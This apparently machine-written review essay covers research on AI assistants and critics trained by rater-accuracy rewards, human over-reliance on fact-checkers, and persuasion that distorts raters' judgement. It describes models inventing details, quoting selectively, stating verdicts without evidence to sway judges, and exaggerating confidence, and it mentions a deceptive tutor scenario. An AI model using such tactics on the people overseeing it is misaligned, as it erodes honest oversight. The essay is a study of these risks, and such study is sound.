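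In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a simpler verdict, in which the listener accepts or rejects the model's answer. They collected ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and had a simulated listener judge them. They then trained three models to prefer answers that led to better outcomes. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one tied for best, rejecting a right answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst.

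The listener had almost no way to check an answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told it to ignore its prior knowledge, and when it had trouble doing so, they deleted the answer from each response, so it had to judge by the tone and details that remained. They then showed answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B, to people recruited online, presenting the answers as those of a teammate in a trivia game. The analysis excluded questions whose answers people already knew.

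| Decisions by human listeners | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

People made the right decision on 41 of 79 answers before training (52%) and 54 of 78 after it (69%). The model gave 37 right answers both times, so all of the improvement came from how it presented its answers. The test involved only five people, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

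Some of that drop probably came from the model declining to answer. In a separate automated test, the share of questions it declined rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, although none of its training examples declined to answer. It mostly declined questions the original model tended to get wrong. Raters can easily reject an "I don't know", so if the human test contained a similar share of them, they could account for most of the 14 extra rejections of wrong answers. This is a good way to make raters accurate, and it involves neither checking nor manipulation.

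The model also changed how it presented answers that it was sure of. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it correctly said December, claimed 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model included more details in its answers and sometimes gave right answers in a more authoritative tone. They hand-coded 100 examples for whether an answer contained details or a personal backstory, but not for whether these were true. They had noticed that untrained models often invent such material, for example by claiming to remember seeing a film in the cinema. The training preferences would favor an invented memory if it helped get a right answer accepted.

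### Listeners that saw the reasoning

Hiding the final answer and showing the reasoning gives the listener more to work with. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained Qwen 2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images as well as text, to predict which of two pictures people would prefer. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a picture. A frozen listener model read the reasoning without the final answer and estimated the probability *p* that the correct picture was the winner. The reward was

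*r* = *r*<sub>format</sub> + 0.5 *r*<sub>correct</sub> + 0.5 max(0, *p* − 0.5),

where *r*<sub>format</sub> is 1 for a properly formatted output and *r*<sub>correct</sub> is 1 for the right choice. Leaving the format term aside, a correct choice earns 0.55 if the reasoning brings the listener to 60% and 0.725 if it brings the listener to 95%. Reasoning that leads the listener firmly toward the wrong picture costs no more than reasoning that leaves it undecided.

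Training with a listener barely changed accuracy on the standard test, raising it from 67.2% to 67.4%. The share of outputs in which the reasoning contradicted the answer fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. A more informative test replaced the reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." On a set of newer images, this barely changed the accuracy of the model trained without a listener (from 72% to 73%), but the model trained with one fell from 76% to 70%, so rewarding the listener's accuracy had made the model depend more on its written reasoning.

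This does not show that the reasoning was good. Gambashidze and colleagues removed only the final answer, so the remaining text could still include a statement that the first picture was clearly better. This is answer leakage, in which a message reveals the answer and the listener can succeed by copying it. A model that states its choice early and then repeats it would also do worse without its reasoning.

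Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made leakage harder by cutting the reasoning short. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, cut off each of its solutions at a random point 30% to 90% of the way through, and had the smaller Qwen2.5-3B finish it. The larger model earned 1 if the smaller one reached the right answer and 0.1 if its own answer was right, plus a formatting reward, so most of its reward came from the smaller model's accuracy.

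The training slightly improved the model's own accuracy, which was 77.0% on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 76.2% for a model trained only on its own answers. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the scores were 84.2% and 82.2%. Late in training, the model trained only on its own answers remained as accurate, but its partial solutions became less useful to the smaller model, so a correct final answer was no longer a good sign that someone else could follow the work.

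Leakage could still explain part of the result, since a solution cut at 90% may already contain the answer, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the smaller model also did better when it saw only the first tenth. However, the smaller model may have benefited from something specific to its own family. With a receiver from Meta's Llama family, the trained model's accuracy was 74.0%, below the 76.2% from ordinary training. Size alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because an even smaller Qwen receiver gave 77.6%. Reasoning that suits a similar model is not necessarily clear to other models, or to human raters, whose habits are very different.

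In these experiments, the recorded answer kept the reward tied to the truth. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead gave partial reasoning to three listener models and rewarded the speaker whenever a listener reached the speaker's own answer, right or wrong. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for one speaker and 2.2 for another. However, when a hint from the user changed their answer, the speakers acknowledged it about four percentage points more often than before.

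Training for correctness alone had the opposite effect, raising accuracy and making the speakers slightly less likely to acknowledge the hint. Combining both aims in one reward did not reliably help, and on a set of hard reasoning problems it left one speaker worse than the untrained model on both measures. Sivakumaran and colleagues got better results by training for agreement first and then adjusting only the final answers toward correctness. Their experiments suggest that models, at least at this size, need separate training for correct answers and for reasoning others can follow.

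### Critics rewarded through a second attempt

Another group of experiments rewards a critic when its comments help a model improve its answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model (the actor) solve a mathematics problem, a second model criticize the solution, and the actor try again. They compared three rewards for the critic, all based on the actor's answers.

| First answer → second answer | Second answer correct | Change in correctness | Correction bonus |
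|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics trained on either of the first two rewards became too cautious. They protected answers that were already right but did little to fix wrong ones. The correction bonus made critics too aggressive, so they fixed more mistakes but also talked the actor out of more right answers. Under every reward, the critic got better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

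The table partly explains this. The first two rewards differ by a fixed amount for any first answer, so they always rank critiques in the same order. Critics can become cautious because a challenge may be more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Suppose a challenge repairs a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time. Under the first two rewards, a challenge raises the expected reward only if the critic is more than 62.5% sure that the answer is wrong. Under the correction bonus, the threshold is 25%, because spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2.

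A yes-or-no verdict avoids this distortion. The critic gains a point for moving a rater from "correct" to "flawed" if the solution is flawed, and loses a point if it is sound. If the rater is equally easy to move in both cases, the critic does best by arguing for whichever verdict is more likely to be true.

Xi and colleagues addressed this by training the critic in two stages. First they rewarded it for judging the original answer correctly, without having the actor try again. Then they rewarded it for the actor's second answer, with a smaller reward for its own judgement and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. With a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard mathematics test, the actor got 36.9% right without a critic, 46.1% with the best critic rewarded only for the actor's answers, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The critic's own judgements improved more, from 69.3%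 to 82.8% correct.

If developers used the first stage to train an assistant that advises raters, it could have the side effect of rewarding the assistant more for stating a verdict without reasons, because its verdicts would be right more often. In *Critique-RL*, a critic that only said "wrong" would have given the actor little help in producing a new solution. But that one word is enough for a rater who only has to decide whether an answer is flawed.

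Some later work also evaluates the critique itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that selecting critiques only by whether the next answer is correct may keep ones that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. Its method keeps a critique only if it also passes a check for relevance and usefulness. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares two rewards. One depends only on whether the revision is better. The other comes from a judge that also sees the critique and considers whether it identified a real weakness and whether the revision addressed it. Checks like these might catch a misleading critique that happened to lead to a good answer. They also bring back a form of approval reward, since the critic is now rewarded for looking useful to the checker.

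### What none of the runs measured

None of these projects classified an assistant's messages, before and after training, by whether they relied on verification, deference or manipulation. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues came closest by hand-coding 100 answers, but their categories describe how an answer sounds. Gambashidze and colleagues counted contradictions between the reasoning and the conclusion, but bad reasoning can still agree with a true conclusion.

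None of these studies measured over-reliance in people, since none compared people's verdicts with and without the assistant. Band and colleagues asked readers to set their own knowledge aside, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions that people knew something about. Those choices suited a study of confidence, but they left out raters who might have caught a mistake. We therefore don't know whether an assistant trained with people who can check its answers would learn to give them evidence.

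The runs also do not show whether the trained messages would have worked equally well for false verdicts, or whether raters could later answer similar questions without help, which experiments on training AI tutors try to measure.

Kenton and colleagues' critic would be a good place to start because its task closely resembles the one in question. Researchers could show the judge the critic's messages from the beginning and end of training, each in three versions: complete, with the reasons removed, and with the reasons replaced by false ones for the same verdict. If the judge were just as accurate with the reasons removed, it was deferring to the critic. If adding false reasons raised its accuracy as much as adding the original ones, the judge was responding to the presence of an argument without checking whether it was sound.

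## Taking the assistant's word: reasonable trust and failure to check

Deferring to an assistant is often sensible. It becomes a problem when the rater's trust no longer depends on how reliable the assistant is.

### Three kinds of trust

Jain and colleagues print a sample report from their AI fact-checker about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The report gives the verdict "accurate" with 95% confidence and quotes three web pages. According to one, adults need 40 mg of the vitamin a day. Another lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries, and the third gives a range of 5 to 50 mg. Raters could accept the verdict for different reasons.

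A rater's trust is proportionate when it matches the source's record. If the fact-checker is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a rater can sensibly accept such a verdict without reading the rest of the report and save the effort for reports with 55% confidence. Jain and colleagues cite Lee and See's 2004 definition, under which reliance is appropriate when trust matches what the system can do.

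Other raters trust the source and ignore warning signs. They would adopt the verdict just as readily at 55% confidence, or notice that 58.8 mg is outside the 5 to 50 mg range and continue without looking into it.

Seeing the verdict first can also bias the check. A rater who has already seen the word "accurate" may read all three quotations but still take 58.8 mg as the true figure and dismiss the low end of the range. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. It is hard to spot because the rater has visibly done some work, and that work can make the rater more confident.

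The difference matters when the verdict is wrong. A rater who trusts the assistant only as much as the evidence warrants will make errors at a rate they had reason to expect. Ignoring warnings or checking in a biased way adds errors that the rater could have avoided.

### The case for copying a better source

Raters who copy a source more accurate than they are produce good labels. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was 87.7% accurate, beating both the average rater and a majority vote among several raters (80.6%). A rater who copied the fact-checker every time would have produced better labels than one who never looked at it.

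People who defer to an assistant only some of the time can be less accurate than if they always deferred. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and knew that it was usually but not always right. They scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored four points higher if they had copied all of them.

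The main objection to copying the assistant's verdict is that the rater no longer checks it. A rater who always copies is wrong whenever the assistant is wrong, so the rater's verdict adds nothing. This does limited harm in training, because the recorded answer exposes the assistant's mistakes. On later questions without recorded answers, the rater may be the only person who can notice those mistakes.

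Jain and colleagues' results show what an independent check can be worth. They kept the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took the majority vote of human raters. People handled only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, but on those the fact-checker was right just 60.5% of the time and the raters did better. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also had search results and quotations. That last figure means that people removed more than a quarter of the fact-checker's errors. Had they copied its verdicts, accuracy would have stayed at 87.7%. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, and some raters in the 91.3% group had practised on earlier rounds, so both gains may be somewhat flattering.)

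So copying is reasonable when the assistant is reliable but wasteful otherwise. Raters need to be able to tell when it is reliable, and that depends partly on what the assistant shows them.

### Ten versions of one fact-checker

Measuring over-reliance requires a recorded answer and the assistant's verdict for each item, plus a group of raters who work without the assistant. Without the unassisted group, assisted raters' low scores on items the assistant gets wrong might only mean that those items are hard.

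Jain and colleagues had all three. They divided raters recruited online into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's report, with warnings that it could mislead them. In the debate version, raters saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from raters working alone.

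| What raters saw | Accuracy where the fact-checker was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without a confidence score (two groups) | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict only | Better | No clear change |
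| Overall verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing reports | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest reports improved raters' accuracy the most when the fact-checker was right, but also reduced it the most when the fact-checker was wrong. Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts averaged 69.8% accuracy over all 280 sentences, not significantly better than the 67.3% of raters working alone. Since they scored 86% where the fact-checker was right, they must have scored roughly 45% where it was wrong, about 16 points below the unassisted group on the same sentences.

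Only search results with quotations helped where the fact-checker was right and did no harm where it was wrong. They were also the only version to raise overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The small gain where the fact-checker was wrong could be chance, or the quotations could have helped even there. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the final verdict and did not separately assess the evidence behind it.

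Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance. In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they were evidently trying harder. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters working alone. Higher pay had reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, perhaps because people can check a maze solution conclusively, which is often impossible with a disputed sentence.

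When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The complete report, with verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%, so practice had not made raters better at resisting wrong verdicts.

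### What a reward based on these raters would favor

A rater-accuracy reward averages over all the training items, so the mix of items matters. Suppose an assistant could choose between sending search results with quotations and sending quotations, reasoning and verdicts. Using the accuracy rates above, including the estimate of 45%, the average rewards would be:

| Share of items where the assistant is right | Quotations without a verdict | Quotations, reasoning and verdicts |
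|---|---|---|
| 60.5% (the low-confidence sentences) | 0.733 | 0.698 |
| 74% | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| 87.7% (all the sentences) | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| 98% | 0.790 | 0.852 |

Above about 74%, training would favor the report that causes over-reliance. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier break-even example, but with rates measured in people. At 87.7%, the reports with verdicts would earn 3.6 points more, even though they leave raters about 19 points less accurate when the assistant is wrong.

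The calculation applies rates from difficult sentences to easier ones, where raters would probably do better with either report. The direction of the result is still plausible, because Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller reports beat quotations alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. A developer who chose the assistant's format by average accuracy could therefore pick one that does harm in the cases where human judgement is most useful.

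One untested remedy would be to give more weight to training items that the assistant gets wrong. Developers would have to record the assistant's own verdict separately from its message. With equal weight on right and wrong items, quotations would score 0.717 and the fuller report 0.655. An assistant that could tell when it was unsure might then assert its verdict on easy items and supply evidence on hard ones, which would suit a rater with proportionate trust. Jain and colleagues similarly varied the format by confidence, but this did no better than using one format throughout, probably because the fact-checker alone already beat assisted people on the easier sentences.

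### People who know the assistant is usually right

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues with GPT-3.5, people showed some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. On average, they raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from 53% to 81%, but they moved toward it less when it was wrong. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the person still reached the right one. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives competently.

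A second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects. For every question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 with an argument for it, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online while recording their screens. Half also received a list of research questions written by the model. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, about what they would have scored by copying GPT-4's answers.

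After doing their research, participants on average grew more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not its conclusion followed.

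That explanation fits, but the experiment doesn't rule out another one. The model may have been wrong on questions where the web is also misleading, so an unbiased researcher would have drifted toward the wrong answer too. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring how people who never saw the model's answer changed their minds on the same questions.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who worked without AI help, but did not report how they compared with the assisted participants. Both groups averaged 73%, but individual scores varied far more among the unassisted. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people this is only suggestive, but seeing the answers may have pulled both weak and strong researchers toward the model's own accuracy. That would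 help the weak researchers, but it would also waste the skill of those best able to catch the model's errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a less forceful kind of advice, showing people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI behavior, and the analysis covered 122 on which the model had low confidence. The model's top answer was right on 46 of these and wrong on 76.

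| Human accuracy | Without suggestions | With two suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because the suggestions helped much less when the model was wrong. Under the definition used here it is not, since accuracy did not fall below the unassisted level. Still, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong, and those who did were right in 22.0% of cases, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions. (People chose for themselves whether to adopt one, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and which questions they faced.)

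An average can also hide over-reliance on individual questions. The 122 questions came from a larger set of 191. In that larger set, Xu and colleagues found 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong and most assisted people answered incorrectly, although most unassisted people answered correctly. Many of these were tedious problems that a careful person could work through alone, and people seem to have used the suggestions as a shortcut. On another 18, most assisted people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions, sometimes because one was nearly right and easy to correct.

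### Testimony, claims and prior verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes model judges that treat a critic model's objection as a claim to verify from those that treat it as testimony to summarize. Relying on that testimony is a form of deference.

The study compared five pairs of stronger and weaker models. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what it was told. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. One of these two judges is the OpenAI model discussed earlier. The other, a model with 4 billion parameters, checked in 61–67% of its correct verdicts without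 a critic and in 25–53% with one. There were only five pairs, and the two weaknesses always appeared together, so we can't tell which one kept the critic from helping.

The successful judges scored within three points of their critics. A judge that copied its critic would get exactly the same score, so these scores cannot show that the judges checked the critics' answers independently. The evidence that they worked through the problems comes from their transcripts.

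Giving a judge tools doesn't guarantee it will rely on what it finds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge assessed the work first on its own, then again after reading a note in which a human expert had supposedly reached the opposite verdict. The note contained no evidence. The table pools results from five sets of tasks.

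| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with a contradicting note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

The judge that was most accurate on its own became the least accurate once a note contradicted every one of its verdicts. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and met the requirements, but failed the agent because the expert had supposedly found a failure. Brown and colleagues had other models classify the overturned verdicts, and 67–75% of those from the two Claude judges fit this pattern. The judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it, ignoring warning signs that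 it had found itself.

Some judges instead changed how they checked the work or interpreted the evidence to fit the note. One agent was supposed to analyze a company's employee database but had invented a table of 12 people. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, discovered about 300,000 real employees and rated the work 25% complete. After reading that an expert considered the work complete, it made only 11 calls, never opened the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. Another judge looked up a museum instrument that the agent had called a huqin and the museum called an erhu. The judge originally accepted the answer because the erhu belongs to the huqin family. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found the same fact and counted it as an error.

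The two Claude judges gave up correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer, while the other two judges gave them up less often in their longer runs. This doesn't show that investigating causes deference, because difficult cases probably take longer and produce verdicts that are easier to overturn. But it suggests that telling a Claude judge to look harder would not be enough.

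The notes did some good as well as harm, since every judge abandoned a wrong verdict more readily than a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that in about a third of the corrections, the judge ran a decisive check it had previously skipped. In another 38%, it reconsidered evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it simply adopted the expert's verdict.

Because of this responsiveness, an assistant rewarded for rater accuracy can increase its reward by asserting a verdict. Suppose the assistant's stated verdict had the same effect as the expert's note. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, contradicting the judge would raise the assistant's average reward whenever the assistant was right in more than 37% of their disagreements. For the other judges, the threshold would be between 25% and 41%. The assistant could therefore gain by stating its verdict without evidence, even if it were wrong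 in most disagreements.

An AI assistant would probably have less influence than a human expert. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues measured how often the judge marked faults it had previously left unmarked in an agent's work after a note claimed, without evidence, that they were present. The judge marked about 80% of these faults when the note credited a domain expert and 38% when it credited another AI judge, which is still a substantial effect.

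With a single added instruction to ignore earlier opinions, the judge, Sonnet 4.6, gave up 5% of correct verdicts rather than 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts rather than 30%. Proportionate trust would keep the corrections that the judge's own investigation supports, and none of the four remedies that Brown and colleagues tried did this.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

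Another option is to withhold the assistant's verdict and show only the evidence. The fact-checking experiments best support this option, at least with inexperienced raters. It takes more of the rater's time. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people took longer over each sentence when they saw evidence. And as the earlier calculation shows, a reward for rater accuracy would often favor restoring the verdict, so developers would have to exclude verdicts by rule.

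A milder version is to let the assistant point out what needs checking without asserting what the rater will find. In the fault-marking test by Brown and colleagues, the judge marked 22–24% of the faults it had left unmarked when asked in a note to check for them, and 46–65% when told in a note that they were present. So a request to check still biases the judge, but much less than an assertion does.

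The assistant can still steer the rater when its verdict is hidden, because it selects the evidence. Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that every quotation matched its source word for word, but it could not guarantee that the quotations were representative. In the strawberry report, an assistant steering the rater toward "accurate" could leave out the page with the range of 5 to 50 mg. The two remaining quotations would be genuine, but both would support that answer. A rater could then infer the hidden verdict from the selection.

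None of these experiments tested selective evidence. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker learned by imitating reports that people wrote, so it had no incentive to choose quotations for their effect on a rater. An assistant trained on rater accuracy would have that incentive. Wen and colleagues' models learned to quote selectively when they were rewarded for approval. An assistant rewarded for rater accuracy would gain from hiding contrary evidence only when its verdict was right, but it would usually treat its verdict as right. Hiding evidence would do the most damage on questions where the verdict was wrong, because the missing quotation might have exposed the error.

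Selecting quotations seems to be what makes the evidence useful, so it can't simply be removed. Raters who saw only the full search results did no better than raters working alone, even though they spent the longest on each sentence. Jain and colleagues always showed the search results alongside the quotations, which gives a careful rater some chance of noticing an omission. But the fact-checker also wrote the search queries, and one in the sample report was "strawberries good source of vitamin C", which is more likely to turn up pages that support the claim.

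An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the accuracy of assisted judgments can depend heavily on who frames the questions. In a second form of assistance, GPT-5-mini divided each problem into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, passed the rest to people and combined the answers. One problem was to judge whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously in a conversation where it was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided this into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation. Although the model had no motive to mislead anyone, none of its questions was about the tutor's behavior, which was what had to be judged. On the small set of deception problems in the test, this method got every answer wrong, while people working alone got some right.

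Raters who can search for themselves depend less on what the assistant selects. After practice, Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, about the same as the 73.3% less experienced raters scored with search results and quotations. Training raters may offer much of the benefit of assistance for fact-checking at this level of difficulty, without letting the assistant decide what they see.

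## Using rater biases in favour of the truth

Raters have predictable weaknesses, such as giving too little weight to good advice and too much to confident wording. An assistant that knows the right verdict can exploit these weaknesses to lead the rater to it. In one experiment, people became more accurate when researchers made advice look more certain than it was, which is the most defensible form of manipulation toward truth.

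### A true verdict without knowledge

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about the nature of knowledge, Socrates considers a jury hearing a case of robbery or assault (201a–c). The jurors did not see the crime, and the water clock gives the speakers too little time to teach them what happened, but a skilled speaker can still persuade them. If the speaker persuades them of the truth, they reach the right verdict with a true judgement but without knowledge. Socrates concludes that true judgement and knowledge are different.

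Myles Burnyeat pointed out in *Socrates and the Jury* (1980) that the passage gives two explanations of what the jurors lack, which don't fit together well. If the problem is that the water clock limits the speeches, a longer trial could have taught them. But if only an eyewitness can know what happened in a robbery, no speech would have been enough. An assistant's rater can check a proof directly, as an eyewitness would, because the steps are on the page, but a rater judging what an AI agent did last month may have to rely on testimony, however honest the assistant is.

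Socrates also allows that the speakers may have persuaded the jury justly. So an honest advocate and a trickster can both leave jurors with a true verdict but no knowledge. If the trickster did something wrong, the jurors' lack of knowledge can't fully explain why it was wrong.

### What makes influence manipulative

Three philosophical accounts of manipulation require neither a selfish motive nor a false conclusion. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues that manipulating people means trying to give them beliefs, desires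 or emotions that fall short of the standards the manipulator accepts. The most obvious example is creating a false impression.

They disagree about some of the things an assistant might do. One comes from an experiment by Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* They started from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, in which a stated probability *p* affects people as if it were

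*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>.

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a forecast has to state 91% for an 80% chance to feel like 80%. Nizri and colleagues adjusted forecasts this way and asked people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Their answers followed the model's predictions more closely with the adjusted figures than with honest ones, but they did not report trusting the adjusted figures more.

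The table compares this case with two others. In one, a fact-checker is right about strawberries but leaves out the one page that seems to contradict it. In the other, an assistant knows that raters skim long solutions, so it puts the faulty line in bold at the top and explains the fault.

| Is it manipulative? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Misleading presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing 91% to convey 80% | Yes, unless the display discloses the adjustment | Unclear, since the rater does weigh the figure | Yes for the figure, though the final impression is accurate |
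| Accurate but selective quotations | Yes, because the rater can't see what is missing | No, since the rater reasons about real evidence | Yes, if the evidence looks more one-sided than it is |
| Bold type on a real fault | No, if the purpose is obvious | Only slightly, because the bold type draws attention to a relevant reason | No |

The bypassing-reason account has trouble classifying selective quotation as manipulation, because a rater can reason well from a biased selection. The hidden-influence account does cover selective quotation, but if secrecy alone counts as manipulation, so do many well-ordered explanations, because readers seldom notice why these persuade them. The misleading-presentation account is probably the most useful to developers, who can compare what a message implies with the information the assistant had. The definition of manipulation toward truth given earlier combines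 this account with the idea of bypassing reason.

Showing raters 91% to convey 80% is still a hard case, because the false figure is meant to give them a true impression. One test is whether the influence would still work if the assistant disclosed it. Bolding a faulty line works just as well after the assistant explains why the line is bold. But raters who know that 91% means 80% can convert it back, and they will then give the 80% too little weight, as they did before.

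### An adviser that exaggerates its confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration that exaggeration can help. Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions of one kind: identifying the period of a painting, matching a photograph to an American city, spotting sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or judging someone's income level from census data. They answered by placing a pointer on a scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. A marker then showed the AI adviser's position on the scale, and they could move their pointer. Their pay rose with their confidence in right answers and fell with their confidence in wrong ones. The researchers told them the advice was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual questions.

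The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without help, not the output of an AI. It therefore tended to be less confident on harder questions, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. In the first phase, people saw this advice unmodified.

| Task | People alone | Advice | People after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
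| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

People moved the pointer on only about half of the questions, and they ended up less accurate than the advice on every task. The researchers used these responses to train a model of how people react. One part predicted whether someone would move the pointer, and another predicted how far. They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would make this simulated person's final answers as good as possible. The display showed

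*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−sign(*A*)(α|*A*| + β)</sup>),

where the sign of *A* gives the adviser's answer and its size gives the adviser's real confidence, in log-odds. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. Raising α makes the displayed confidence climb faster, and β sets a minimum. With β = 1, for example, the display never shows less than 73%. The formula cannot change which answer the adviser recommends. The search settled on a large β, so even weak advice looked fairly confident.

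This search was a miniature version of training with a rater-accuracy reward. It adjusted two numbers instead of a whole language model, and its only objective was to bring the simulated person's answers closer to the truth, with no instruction to exaggerate.

Band and colleagues used a similar logarithmic score to train a model to state its confidence honestly. The result here is the opposite because these participants discounted the stated confidence, while Band and colleagues' readers largely took it at face value. Suppose that advice is right 80% of the time, and a reader with no opinion moves only halfway from 50% to the stated figure. Honestly stating 80% leaves the reader at 65%, for an average score of −0.55. Exaggerating to 100% leaves the reader at 75% and raises the average score to −0.51.

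In simulation, the exaggerated display raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested it on 50 new American participants per task, randomly assigning each to the honest or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities, where the advice was best. They repeated those two tasks with 50 British participants per task, using the same settings. Exaggeration raised these participants' accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings, 1.7 for cities and 5.2 overall. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009), and the rise in confidence in the right answer was even clearer.

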